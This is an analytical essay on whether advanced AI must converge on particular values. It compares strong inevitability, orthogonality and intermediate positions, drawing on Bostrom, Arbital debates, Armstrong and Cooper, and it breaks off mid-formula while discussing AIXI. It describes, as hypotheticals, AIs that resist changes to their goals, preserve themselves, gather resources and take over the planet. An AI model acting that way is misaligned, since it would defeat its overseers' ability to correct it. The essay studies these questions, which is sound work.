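# Must advanced AI converge on particular values? Inevitability, orthogonality and the positions between them

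## The claim that advanced AI must end up with particular values

People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree over whether a mind's intelligence determines what it wants. Strong inevitability is the claim that all sufficiently advanced agents end up with the same particular goals, whatever their makers intended. (An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, whether a person, an animal or a program.) The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. People have often argued as if one of these two claims had to be true.

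The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligent version, far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, that resists every attempt to change its goal. In his story, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the AI starts turning the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned this kind of AI on the Extropians' mailing list. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had a different accident in mind, in which people give an AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary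 to them. Both versions assume that an AI could be clever enough to take over a planet and still never come to find its goal pointless.

An inevitabilist denies that such an AI could exist, or at least that it could last. Two examples of this belief appear in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article that Yudkowsky wrote with others for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to want what their makers intend). In one, whatever AI people build will turn out to pursue only its own survival. In the other, an AI built to make paperclips would think about that goal, reject it as stupid, and come to value all sapient life. These beliefs contradict each other, and people could hold them for different reasons, but both imply that the designers' intentions make no difference in the end.

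### Intelligence, goals and utility functions

These claims depend heavily on what "intelligence" means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A smuggler and a customs officer who work the same coast want opposite things, but both need to know its tides, and either could be the more intelligent in this sense.

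Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from "rationality", which some philosophers take to include having sensible ends. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. This man will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that the preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man could still be intelligent, since he might be extremely good at scheduling painful events for Tuesdays.

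If "intelligence" is defined to include having good ends, orthogonality is false by definition. Bostrom prefers a thinner definition, without that requirement, because it bears most directly on what a system would do. An AI that could outplan every government on Earth would have that power whether or not its ends counted as reasonable.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. As Bostrom remarks, hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. Survival can be either kind of goal. Humans often seem to value it for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer might not, but it would still usually avoid destruction, because fewer paperclips would exist without it. It would replace itself with a successor that made more paperclips if it could.

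Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental ones: staying in existence, keeping their present final goals, improving their own reasoning, improving their technology and acquiring resources. He calls this instrumental convergence, and it is easy to confuse with inevitability. Someone who watched two AIs guard their power supplies and gather raw materials might conclude that they had the same final goal, even if one's was to make paperclips and the other's was to count the grains of sand on a beach. Strong inevitability is a claim about final goals, and one would expect this shared behaviour whether that claim is true or false.

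Writers on the subject often describe an agent's final goals with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected number, which is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In *Paperclip maximizer*, a separate LessWrong entry under the same name, Yudkowsky gives the imaginary AI a utility equal in effect to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. Suppose the AI can either make 1,000 paperclips that each last an hour, or try a method with a one per cent chance of making ten paperclips that each last ten years. The safe option is worth 3.6 million paperclip-seconds. Ten paperclips lasting ten years would be worth roughly 3.2 billion, and a one per cent chance of them is worth about 32 million, so the AI gambles. The function has no term for people, science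 or the AI's own safety, so these affect its choices only so far as they affect the number of paperclips.

### Bostrom's statement of orthogonality

In 2012, Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. He held that more or less every combination of the two is possible in principle.

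The "more or less" covers some exceptions that he names. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligent part.

Bostrom meant the thesis to correct anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human motives into things that are not human. He quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently took her attractiveness for a property of the woman herself, and forgot that an alien would need a reason to find her attractive. Bostrom thinks people make a similar mistake about AI. Compared with the full range of possible minds, all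 human minds are very similar, even those of the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, so the motives that all humans share can look like motives that any mind would have. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

Bostrom concludes that nobody may "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, benevolent concern for others and a lack of interest in material possessions. He thinks people might manage to build one that has these values, but that it is equally possible, and probably easier, to build one that values only calculating the digits of pi. That possibility is enough to refute the assumption that a superintelligence is certain to have such values, so he does not estimate which goals real AI systems will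 have.

### The exchange on Arbital

Other people asked more of the thesis. By the end of 2015 Arbital had a page on it where readers could vote on how likely they thought it was and leave comments. On 15 January 2016 Anton Geraschenko (2016) wrote there that he was sceptical, mainly because of how people used the idea. When they defended it they gave it a reading that was "true-but-useless". When they drew conclusions from it they gave it one that was "useful-but-implausible", and they might not notice the switch. He asked readers to consider five statements, each to the effect that there are arbitrarily powerful agents of a certain kind:

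1. agents with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A;
2. agents whose goal is to maximize paperclips;
3. agents whose goal is to maximize phlogiston, a substance that early chemists wrongly thought burning things gave off;
4. agents that are not reflective, which is to say that they do not examine their own thinking;
5. agents whose values agree with humanity's.

The supporters of orthogonality that Geraschenko had talked to rejected circular preferences. The standard reason is that an agent that prefers A to B, C to A, and B to C would keep paying to swap one for the next until it had no money left. The supporters therefore said that "any goal" did not include circular ones. Geraschenko suspected that powerful agents would run into further restrictions once they understood enough about the world.

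This left him with two ways to read the thesis. If "any goal" means any goal that our present understanding of intelligence does not rule out, he thought the thesis was probably false, because that understanding is incomplete. If it means any goal that powerful agents can have, he thought the thesis was a tautology that distracts people from finding out which goals those are. He wanted people to narrow down the possible minds as well as the possible goals. If powerful agents without reflection can easily exist, he wrote, then perhaps "mind space" is too broad a notion to be useful.

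Yudkowsky agreed in reply that agents without reflection might exist in theory, but said it was unclear that most AIs would be like that in the long run. He saw no difference between paperclips and phlogiston as goals. The circular preferences puzzled him, because every argument he knew of that depended on orthogonality would still hold without them: "A friendly one should still exist, a paperclip maximizer should still exist." He accepted that one argument for the thesis, from the sheer number of possible minds, would support circular preferences equally well, and that it might be too crude to do more than prompt an intuition.

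Geraschenko compared the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers. There are infinitely many, but a theorem shows that none of them does. It seemed likely to him that some theorem would eventually show that high cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

Yudkowsky then explained the purpose of the early arguments. The page at that time listed six, in order of increasing strength, and he did not think the first two (the number of possible minds, and David Hume's view that reason does not dictate what we want) were sufficient. They were meant to correct a mistaken way of thinking. Someone who asks what this strange new species "AI" will want has already assumed that all AIs want the same thing. It helps such a person to see that a claim about all AIs has many chances to be wrong, while a claim that at least one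 AI has some property has many chances to be right. He said the later arguments were the ones that would not also prove that powerful agents with circular preferences exist.

Geraschenko granted the point about the frame of mind and agreed that strong inevitability was unreasonable, "but that's not the only alternative to Orthogonality". The later arguments did not persuade him either. In the copy of the discussion on LessWrong, he objected to one of them, the argument that agents which can rewrite themselves will try to keep their goals. He pointed out that an agent could try to keep a goal and still be unable to grow powerful while keeping it, and that circular preferences might be an example.

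Geraschenko was right about the logic. Suppose that advanced agents could have only three final goals: their own survival, knowledge, or paperclips. Strong inevitability would be false, because advanced agents could have different final goals. Orthogonality would also be false, because no advanced agent could have human welfare, or countless other goals, as its final goal. Two advanced agents with different final goals are enough to refute strong inevitability, but orthogonality requires vastly more. Yudkowsky's reply about circular preferences also suggests that his practical conclusions didn't need the full orthogonality thesis, since he was content so long as a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer could both exist.

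The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) had made a related complaint on the same page eighteen days before Geraschenko. He found it odd to argue for a thesis without describing any plausible way it could be false. The only alternative on the page was inevitability, which he said philosophers might take seriously but which did not seem plausible to him. He had in mind other ways the thesis could fail, involving efficiency and competition, and warned that most of the plausible ones would be bad news.

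### What hangs on the answer

Arbital treats orthogonality as a key premise for two propositions of practical importance. The first is that people can build a nice AI. The second is that they can also try and fail, and that the AI they get by mistake will not then decide to be nice on its own. Grim inevitability contradicts the first, because if every advanced AI came to want only its own survival, no amount of care could produce a nice one. Hopeful inevitability contradicts the second, because an AI with badly chosen goals would correct them once it was clever enough. The main task would then be to get through the period before it did so.

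Bostrom had already given a reason in 2003 to doubt that an AI would correct its own values. An agent judges its options, including changing its top goal, by the goals it has at the time. In his example, a friend who wanted to turn himself into someone who would hurt you would not be your friend. Bostrom meant this as reassurance that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximizer would keep making paperclips. He restricted the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, and observed that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have one.

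Christiano warned about the cases between orthogonality and strong inevitability. He wrote that when he imagined orthogonality failing, human values seemed to him much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that a powerful agent could not have. A nice AI would then be impossible to build, and a bad one would still not become nice, even though nothing like strong inevitability would be true.

None of this establishes how likely a bad outcome is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a later version of Geraschenko's charge that writers show almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible, but readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and conclude that a well-aligned AI is extremely unlikely. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expect an unprecedented catastrophe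 if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). That forecast needs premises about how people will build AI and what it will then do, which orthogonality doesn't provide. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against Yudkowsky that AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely where it matters. If he is right, an AI could be safe to use without ever coming to share human values.

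## Which positions lie between inevitability and orthogonality

Geraschenko was right that strong inevitability is not the only alternative to orthogonality, but he did not say what the others are. Some are claims about which goals an advanced agent could have. Others are about which goals AI will probably have, given how people build it. Still others are about how much efficiency an agent gives up by having one goal rather than another. People have used the word "orthogonality" for all three kinds of claim, so two people who seem to disagree about it may be answering different questions.

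### Which goals are possible

A "goal" here means everything an agent wants for its own sake, so an agent that wants both survival and knowledge has a different goal from one that wants only survival. Let G be the set of tractable goals, and let S be the set of those that some sufficiently advanced agent could have. Arbital counts an agent as sufficiently advanced if it can invent new technologies and build things like a Dyson sphere (a shell of energy collectors around a star), even if a philosopher might think it lacks something.

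Arbital explains what makes a goal tractable with a thought experiment in which powerful aliens offer people a fortune for achieving it. If the aliens wanted paperclips, people would know how to start earning the money. If the aliens wanted the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, people could not earn it, because that goal contradicts itself. People would also have no way to pursue the money if the aliens paid them each time a scrambled code number, computed from the quantum state of the universe, came out as zero. Goals like the last two fall outside G, so agents' inability to pursue them is not an objection to orthogonality.

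The test covers only the difficulty of finding actions that would achieve the goal. Suppose people could easily make paperclips for money, but every agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake lost interest as it became cleverer. Paperclips would then be in G but not in S, and orthogonality would be false. The test partly answers Geraschenko's worry that the thesis is a tautology, because what is in G doesn't depend on which goals powerful agents can hold. Arbital's statement also excludes his example of circular preferences, because it is about goals that give each outcome a score, and no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

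Four positions are then easy to state:

- Strong inevitability: S has exactly one member.
- Weak orthogonality: S is the same set as G.
- Incompleteness: S is smaller than G.
- Convergence: S is small.

The terms "incompleteness" and "convergence" come from *General purpose intelligence* (2012), a paper by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. He defined incompleteness as the claim that there are some goals no human-designed superintelligence could have, and convergence as the claim that every such superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals, though he did not say how small. Strong inevitability is the extreme case of convergence, in which the set contains only one goal.

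Strong inevitability and weak orthogonality can both be true only if G has one member. It has more, since people could make either paperclips or staples for a fee. Both positions are false if S has at least two members but lacks some tractable goal. Incompleteness is the denial of weak orthogonality. Convergence implies incompleteness because G is enormous, but the reverse does not hold, since S could lack a handful of goals and still be enormous. Armstrong noted that incompleteness is enough to contradict orthogonality, although people are often arguing about convergence.

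These relations hold only if the definitions cover the same agents. Armstrong's two definitions cover superintelligences that humans could design, while weak orthogonality on Arbital covers every possible agent. A paperclip maximizer might be possible even if humans had no method for designing one. In that case, weak orthogonality could be true of possible agents while incompleteness was true of the ones humans could design.

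Armstrong also thought the orthogonality thesis was false if taken literally, so he defended a restricted version. This version excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as Bostrom's example of a desire to be stupid. It also excludes goals too complex for an agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or five years to check.

Some readers thought that exceptions like these conceded too much. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that Bostrom called his own constraints "weak" in 2012 but had dropped the word by the time of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The essay argues that the exceptions defeat the literal thesis, because there are vast numbers of goals that a limited mind cannot hold and vast numbers of others that undermine themselves. The point about limited minds does not affect S, which concerns only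 advanced agents, but a defender of orthogonality has to exclude self-undermining goals explicitly, as Armstrong did. The essay still holds that the goals of possible minds could vary much more than people tend to imagine.

### A case with four goals

Suppose there are only four tractable goals: survival, knowledge, paperclips and human welfare. Each is either in S or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets. Excluding the empty set, which would mean that no advanced agent could have any of the four goals, leaves 15.

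Four of the 15 sets contain a single goal, and each is a form of strong inevitability. Grim inevitability, for example, contains only survival. The set containing all four goals is weak orthogonality. The other ten sets contain two or three goals each and are neither strong inevitability nor weak orthogonality.

If someone proved that one advanced agent could want survival and another could want paperclips, that would refute all four forms of inevitability. The set of possible goals would then be survival and paperclips alone, those two plus knowledge, those two plus human welfare, or all four. Only the last of these is orthogonality. Two of the four sets leave out human welfare. These are the cases Christiano worried about, in which people could build a paperclip maximizer but not an AI that wanted what they want.

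The gap widens as the number of goals grows. With ten goals there are 1,023 non-empty sets, of which ten are forms of inevitability, one is orthogonality and 1,012 are neither. Showing that two of the goals are possible rules out all ten forms of inevitability but leaves 256 sets, only one of which is orthogonality. Nobody could establish orthogonality one example at a time, so its defenders need an argument that covers every goal at once. Armstrong's main attempt begins with idealised agents that would work with any goal.

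A single goal that no possible advanced agent could have would refute weak orthogonality. But the claim that such a goal exists is a claim about every possible advanced agent, and proving it would probably take something like the theorem Geraschenko hoped for. This is why each side can feel that the burden of proof lies with the other.

### Which goals are likely

The four remaining sets may not be equally probable, so we can't infer from their number that orthogonality has a one-in-four chance. A goal belongs to S if at least one possible agent could have it, even if nobody ever builds that agent, so we can't tell from S what AI will actually want.

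Some readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and treat the thesis as a claim of statistical independence, meaning that you can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Suppose that at every level of intelligence, 90% of agents want survival and 10% want knowledge. Intelligence and goals are then independent, because knowing that an agent is brilliant doesn't change the odds that it wants survival. Yet nearly all of these agents want the same thing, and none of them wants paperclips or human welfare.

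Weak orthogonality can also be true when intelligence and values are strongly correlated. Suppose that 10% of dull agents and 90% of brilliant ones want human welfare, and that the rest of each group is divided among the other three goals. Intelligence and concern for human welfare are then strongly correlated, but there are still brilliant agents with each of the four goals.

Arbital's article lists three further claims, and remarks that most of the practical implications of orthogonality or inevitability depend on them. All three are about the methods of building advanced AI that humans could feasibly use:

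- Implementation dependence: these methods vary enough to yield both AI with the intended values and AI without them.
- Value loadability: at least one method leaves its users free to give the AI any goal they choose.
- Pragmatic inevitability: there is some goal such that almost all the methods yield an agent that ends up behaving as if it pursued that goal, perhaps among others.

Value loadability is the most demanding of these positions for an optimist. If it is true, and people can also describe the values they intend, they can build an AI that has those values. They could use the same method to build one that lacks them, so implementation dependence would also be true. Implementation dependence does not imply value loadability, because one method might produce only AIs that care about human welfare and another only AIs that care about paperclips.

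To see how these claims combine with the earlier ones, suppose that people have 100 feasible methods for building advanced AI. Ninety-seven produce an agent that wants survival, whatever its makers intend. The other three produce agents that want knowledge, paperclips and human welfare, respectively. Weak orthogonality is true because all four goals are possible, even among agents that humans could build. Pragmatic inevitability is also true because almost every method produces an agent that wants survival. If the makers want human welfare, implementation dependence is true too.

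Now suppose that advanced agents can have only two of the four goals, paperclips and human welfare, and that 50 methods lead to each. Weak orthogonality, strong inevitability and pragmatic inevitability are then all false, and implementation dependence is again true. Neither of these two cases fits on a single line from inevitability to orthogonality. The case with 97 methods is at the orthogonality end if we ask which goals are possible, but close to the inevitability end if we ask which goal most methods produce.

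Arbital adds that implementation dependence refutes casual predictions that future AIs will all "want" some particular thing. This is correct if the prediction is that every method will lead to that thing. But pragmatic inevitability allows exceptions, so it is compatible with implementation dependence, and both are true in the example with 97 methods.

The definition of pragmatic inevitability is also loose because it refers only to how an agent behaves. Bostrom's instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect most advanced agents to behave as if they wanted resources. On a generous reading, that alone might make pragmatic inevitability true, even if every agent had a different final goal. To be a claim about values, pragmatic inevitability has to mean that almost all methods yield agents with some final goal in common.

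The share of AIs that will have a goal depends on which methods laboratories use, so it can differ from the share of methods that lead to that goal. If only one method in 100 led to AIs that cared about human welfare, but every laboratory used it, every AI would have that goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with predicting an AI's goals from how it is made. In 2012 he wrote that if designers can give an AI a stable goal, one can predict it from the designers' goals, and that a digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives.

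Armstrong went further and expected one version of the orthogonality thesis to stop holding over time. He argued that it makes sense to treat almost any goal as one that a superintelligence might have while nobody knows how people will build it. He expected the possibilities to narrow as people learn which methods work and what the designers want. By the eve of the first AIs, this version would have "pretty much collapsed", and the most likely outcome would be either the goals the designers wanted or some specific mistake. People could still, in theory, build an AI with any goal.

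Two essays from 2026 reject claims that advanced AIs are likely to have arbitrary goals without denying that such AIs are possible, though one essay is less clear about this. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. It argues against "empirical orthogonality", the claim that AIs could plausibly still end up with arbitrary and stupid goals after realistic training, competition and self-modification. Despite the title, this is different from what Yudkowsky calls strong orthogonality, which is about how much extra difficulty a goal adds to building an intelligent agent.

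*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explicitly objects to the orthogonality thesis. It calls scenarios in which an AI pursues dangerous instrumental goals "highly unrealistic" because, it says, they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that the two evolved together in living things to support survival and growth, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and values to be correlated in evolved creatures. It is a reason to expect the same in AI only if the way people make AI ties knowledge to values in a similar way. Even then, it would not show that any particular goal was impossible.

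### What a goal costs

Under weak orthogonality, some goals could require an agent to use far more resources than others. Suppose all four goals are possible, but an agent that wants human welfare needs twice as much computing power as the others to reach the same level of skill. Then weak orthogonality is true and strong orthogonality is false. Under strong orthogonality, an agent that wants paperclips need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", and no goal adds any difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

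Arbital explains strong orthogonality by comparing an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake with a superintelligence that makes them only because aliens are paying it. If the thesis is true, the first agent can be at least as good at making paperclips as the second. The thesis would be false if the first agent needed a blind spot to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, and if that blind spot made it worse at thinking about other things. The paid superintelligence would need no such blind spot, because it could admit that paperclips were pointless and keep making them for the money.

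In the comments on Arbital, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to settle how much less efficient a goal would have to make an agent for orthogonality to be false. Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis should count as true if a paperclip maximizer could think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, which required efficiency to approach 100 per cent as the agent became more sophisticated. Even with a threshold of 50 per cent, he considered the thesis only "very likely" and 99 per cent confidence much too high.

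He illustrated the effect of a small handicap with a toy model in which two projects race to take over the world and the more productive one wins. Productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project with a five per cent handicap then wins about 48 per cent of the time instead of 50. The handicap matters more if the race is long enough for luck to average out, or if there are more competitors. Overall, he called a loss of that size "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

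Christiano pointed out that any physical system probably has limited resources, so if "can exist" means "can exist in our universe", an agent that needs too much computing power cannot exist. The line between weak and strong orthogonality, which is clear for imaginary agents with unlimited computing power, is therefore rather blurred for real ones.

*Orthogonality is Expensive* describes full orthogonality as one end of a trade-off between generality and specialisation. An AI that keeps its goal separate from the rest of its mind has to search for a plan to achieve it, whereas one that specialises in a single goal can learn good responses in advance and ignore whatever is irrelevant to that goal. If this is right, a machine that accepts any goal will need more computation, which is a problem for value loadability. Strong orthogonality could still be true, because a specialised paperclip maker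 might need no more computation than a specialised protector of human welfare.

### How goals change as an agent grows

Armstrong's thesis is about which agents can exist. He set aside how intelligence and goals might vary in what he called a "dynamical" sense, and explicitly declined to defend the claim that an agent could become more intelligent without any change in what it wants, which is a natural reading of Bostrom's phrase "freely vary".

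A superintelligent paperclip maximizer might be possible even if every AI that started out wanting paperclips came to want something else on its way to superintelligence, because someone might be able to build one that was superintelligent from the start. Diagonality (the claim that final goals tend towards a single point as intelligence increases) and Jessica Taylor's obliqueness (the claim that greater intelligence tends to change values without making them all converge) are mainly about how values change as an agent becomes more intelligent. People who hold either view can accept that Armstrong's agents are possible and still expect real ones to turn out differently, provided that real ones have to start out less intelligent and develop from there.

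### The charge that possibility turns into likelihood

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), Sasha Cooper accuses AI safety advocates of a "motte and bailey" argument, which means making a bold claim and, when someone challenges it, retreating to a modest one that is easier to defend.

Cooper's motte is the claim of possibility, and the "outer bailey" is the claim of near-independence, together with the gloomy conclusion people draw from it. Between them is an "inner bailey", the claim that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly. Cooper finds the inner bailey plausible but thinks arguments for the motte give it almost no support.

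The outer bailey combines independence with the observation that only a tiny part of all possible motives is compatible with human survival. These two claims don't show that disaster is almost certain, because independence means only that the mixture of goals is the same at every level of intelligence. If nearly all AIs, clever or not, cared about human welfare, independence would hold and the danger would be small. The conclusion also requires assuming that goals are spread more or less evenly over all possible goals, as if drawn at random.

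Cooper ran two small polls on what people took the thesis to mean. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that there is "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and final goals. Someone objected that "no relationship" might mean only that neither logically implies the other. When Cooper reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers that described theoretical possibility. However, an early comment calling the lack of any statistical relationship "clearly false" may have put people off the alternative. Cooper guessed from the polls that between 20 and 80 per cent of people in the effective altruism movement who knew of the thesis took it to mean independence, and the polls hardly justify a narrower range.

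Cooper also found published examples. The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario that people most associate with *Superintelligence*, wrote that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. One reader admitted in a comment on the essay to having believed that the orthogonality thesis was the main reason researchers were worried.

The essay lists nine ways in which intelligence and motives might be related, and Cooper regards all but two as plausible. Cooper thinks the one that may matter most is that most builders want an AI that is compatible with human beings. If such an AI is not much harder to build than any other, most AIs will be compatible. Another possibility is that evolution took the easiest route to intelligence. People might then have to copy brains or imitate evolution, and the resulting AIs would have motives like those of evolved creatures.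 Or perhaps no mind can model social behaviour well without feeling some real social responsibility. Cooper adds in a footnote that intelligence can expose conflicts between goals. As a child, Cooper wanted to be both a palaeontologist and an astronaut, but gave up on doing both after realising how different the skills were. If cleverer minds find more of these conflicts, their goals might become more alike, unless they acquire new goals as fast as they drop old ones.

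Cooper takes no view on how likely these possibilities are either, but they show that someone can accept the motte and still expect a strong correlation. The correlation might also be unwelcome. Cooper notes that Bostrom himself asserted a relationship when he wrote that simple goals, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build into an AI than human goals.

Such a correlation is harder to graph because the goals on Bostrom's second axis have no natural order. There is no reason, for example, to put knowledge above or below paperclips. Cooper suggests first choosing a standard, such as how far an agent's motives conform to a particular moral theory, and then asking how that varies with intelligence. Finding no correlation between intelligence and one standard would not rule out a correlation with another.

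Defenders of the thesis replied that it had only ever claimed possibility. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes told Cooper that the motte is the "real" orthogonality thesis. He wrote that other arguments are needed to conclude that alignment is hard, such as arguments about instrumental convergence or about training that gives an AI the wrong motives, and he thought Cooper had overstated how many experts overlooked this. Byrnes accepted that intelligence and goals are roughly independent across all possible intelligent algorithms. He thought it much less likely that an AI built by human programmers would have a randomly chosen goal, although he was pessimistic about the outcome. Cooper answered that the essay was about non-experts, many of whom decide where to give money or what career to follow.

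Cooper and Byrnes also disagreed about Armstrong's phrase that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have. Cooper thought readers would naturally take this to mean that every goal was about equally likely. Byrnes called that unfair, and he seems to be right about the word "constraint". A driving licence puts very little constraint on where people drive, but they are still much more likely to drive to some places, such as work, than to others.

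Another commenter offered Yudkowsky's exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan as an example of the mistake. Caplan (2016) had asked people who feared one catastrophe above all others why they did, and he reprinted Yudkowsky's answer. Yudkowsky began with orthogonality, then added instrumental convergence and the possibility that AIs would gain abilities very quickly. He concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem, because an AI is "not automatically nice" and "by default" does harmful things. The commenter objected that this shows only that AI might be unfriendly. Cars could also have any goal in principle, the commenter argued, but this is little evidence of which goals they will have. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had immediately given further reasons why the problem might be difficult, and the commenter admitted to not having seen them.

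That answer only partly resolves the complaint. Orthogonality supports the words "not automatically nice", but "by default" is a claim about what usually happens. Supporting that claim requires instrumental convergence and some account of which goals people will give to AI.

The orthogonality thesis can be worth stating even if it is only a claim about possibility. The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called it "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* replies that without the thesis, someone might rush to build a superintelligence, believing it would discover the meaning of life and then achieve it. The essay notes that the young Yudkowsky made a similar argument and later changed his mind, partly because of his reasoning about orthogonality. In the comments, a critic who accepts the possibility claim answers that the claim is compatible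 with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1. Both are right, since the thesis can rule out a guarantee of good goals without showing how likely bad ones are.

### The positions compared

| Position | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong inevitability | All sufficiently advanced agents end up with the same final goals | Two possible advanced agents that keep different final goals |
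| Convergence | All superintelligences humans could design would have one of a small set of goals | Designs within human reach that cover a wide range of goals |
| Incompleteness | No superintelligence humans could design would have certain goals | A demonstration that humans could design one with any tractable goal |
| Weak orthogonality | For every tractable goal, some advanced agent could pursue it | One tractable goal that no advanced agent could have |
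| Strong orthogonality | Such an agent need be no more complicated, inefficient or unstable than its goal requires | One tractable goal that always makes an agent worse at thinking or less stable |
| Statistical independence | An agent's intelligence tells you nothing about its goals | Any goal that is more common at one level of intelligence than at another |
| Implementation dependence | Feasible methods can yield both AI with the intended values and AI without them | Proof that every feasible method yields the intended values, or that none does |
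| Value loadability | At least one feasible method works with any goal its users choose | Proof that every feasible method restricts the choice of goal |
| Pragmatic inevitability | Almost all feasible methods yield an agent that pursues some one goal, perhaps among others | For every goal, a substantial share of methods that yield agents without it |
| Diagonality | Final goals tend towards a single point as intelligence increases | Agents whose goals generally stay apart however intelligent they become |
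| Obliqueness | Greater intelligence tends to change values without making them all converge | Agents that generally keep their values as they grow, or that all end up with the same ones |

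## Arguments that minds with strange goals can exist

If two advanced agents had different final goals, strong inevitability would be false. No known agent is advanced enough to build a Dyson sphere, so nobody can point to such a pair, and people who think such agents can exist have to rely on arguments. These range from a simple count of possible minds to proofs about agents that can rewrite themselves.

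### The number of possible minds

Arbital's first argument is based on the number of possible minds. Suppose that a complete description of a mind takes up a million bits, about as much as a small photograph. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, a number with 301,030 digits. A single example would prove that a mind can have a given property and refute the claim that none can, and any of these descriptions could be that example. It can therefore seem reckless to insist that none of these minds is both brilliant and devoted to paperclips.

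However, the chances may not be independent. If each description independently had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being a brilliant paperclip maximizer, there would be an enormous number of them. But if something about intelligence rules such minds out, there are none, however many descriptions there are. Geraschenko makes this point in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (2016) with a comparison to prime factorizations. There are exactly as many whole numbers that fit into a million bits as there are minds, and none of those numbers has two different prime factorizations.

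Arbital tests its counting argument by asking whether it would also prove that some minds think 2 + 2 = 5. It would, and there may well be such minds among the 2^1,000,000. But one would expect them to be weak, to have other defects, or to be unlikely to occur in the real world. Someone who thinks paperclips are as absurd a goal as 5 is an answer will expect the same of paperclip maximizers. Arbital concludes that for such a person the counting argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of orthogonality, which presumably means only that such a mind is possible, even if it is weak.

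As Yudkowsky conceded to Geraschenko, the count of possible minds "doesn't finish the story". It refutes neither inevitability nor orthogonality, nor any position between them. But it shifts the burden of proof, because anyone who believes in strong inevitability needs a reason that covers every possible advanced mind, as the theorem about prime factorizations covers every integer.

The count also leaves out a difference between the two strange minds. A mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5 will get its engineering wrong, whereas one that wants paperclips can do the same engineering as anyone else. Nobody has designed an agent that works well and lets its maker choose what 2 and 2 add up to, but people have designed agents, at least on paper, that let their makers choose the goal.

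### AIXI, a formula with a space for the goal

The best-known of these agents is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and explains at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003). At each step, the agent acts, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is just a number. The agent tries to collect the largest total reward over its lifetime.

If the agent knew exactly how the environment would respond to its actions, it could compare every possible way of behaving and pick the one with the highest total reward. If it knew only the probabilities of those responses, it could pick the one with the highest expected total. Usually it knows neither, so Hutter borrows an idea from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length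 in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments start with more weight than complicated ones. As observations come in, weight shifts towards the environments that made those observations more likely.

AIXI as Hutter first defined it wants only reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the total reward with a utility function u, which can score the whole history of the agent's actions and observations in almost any way. Slightly simplified, their agent follows the policy π (a rule for what to do in every situation) that gives the highest value of

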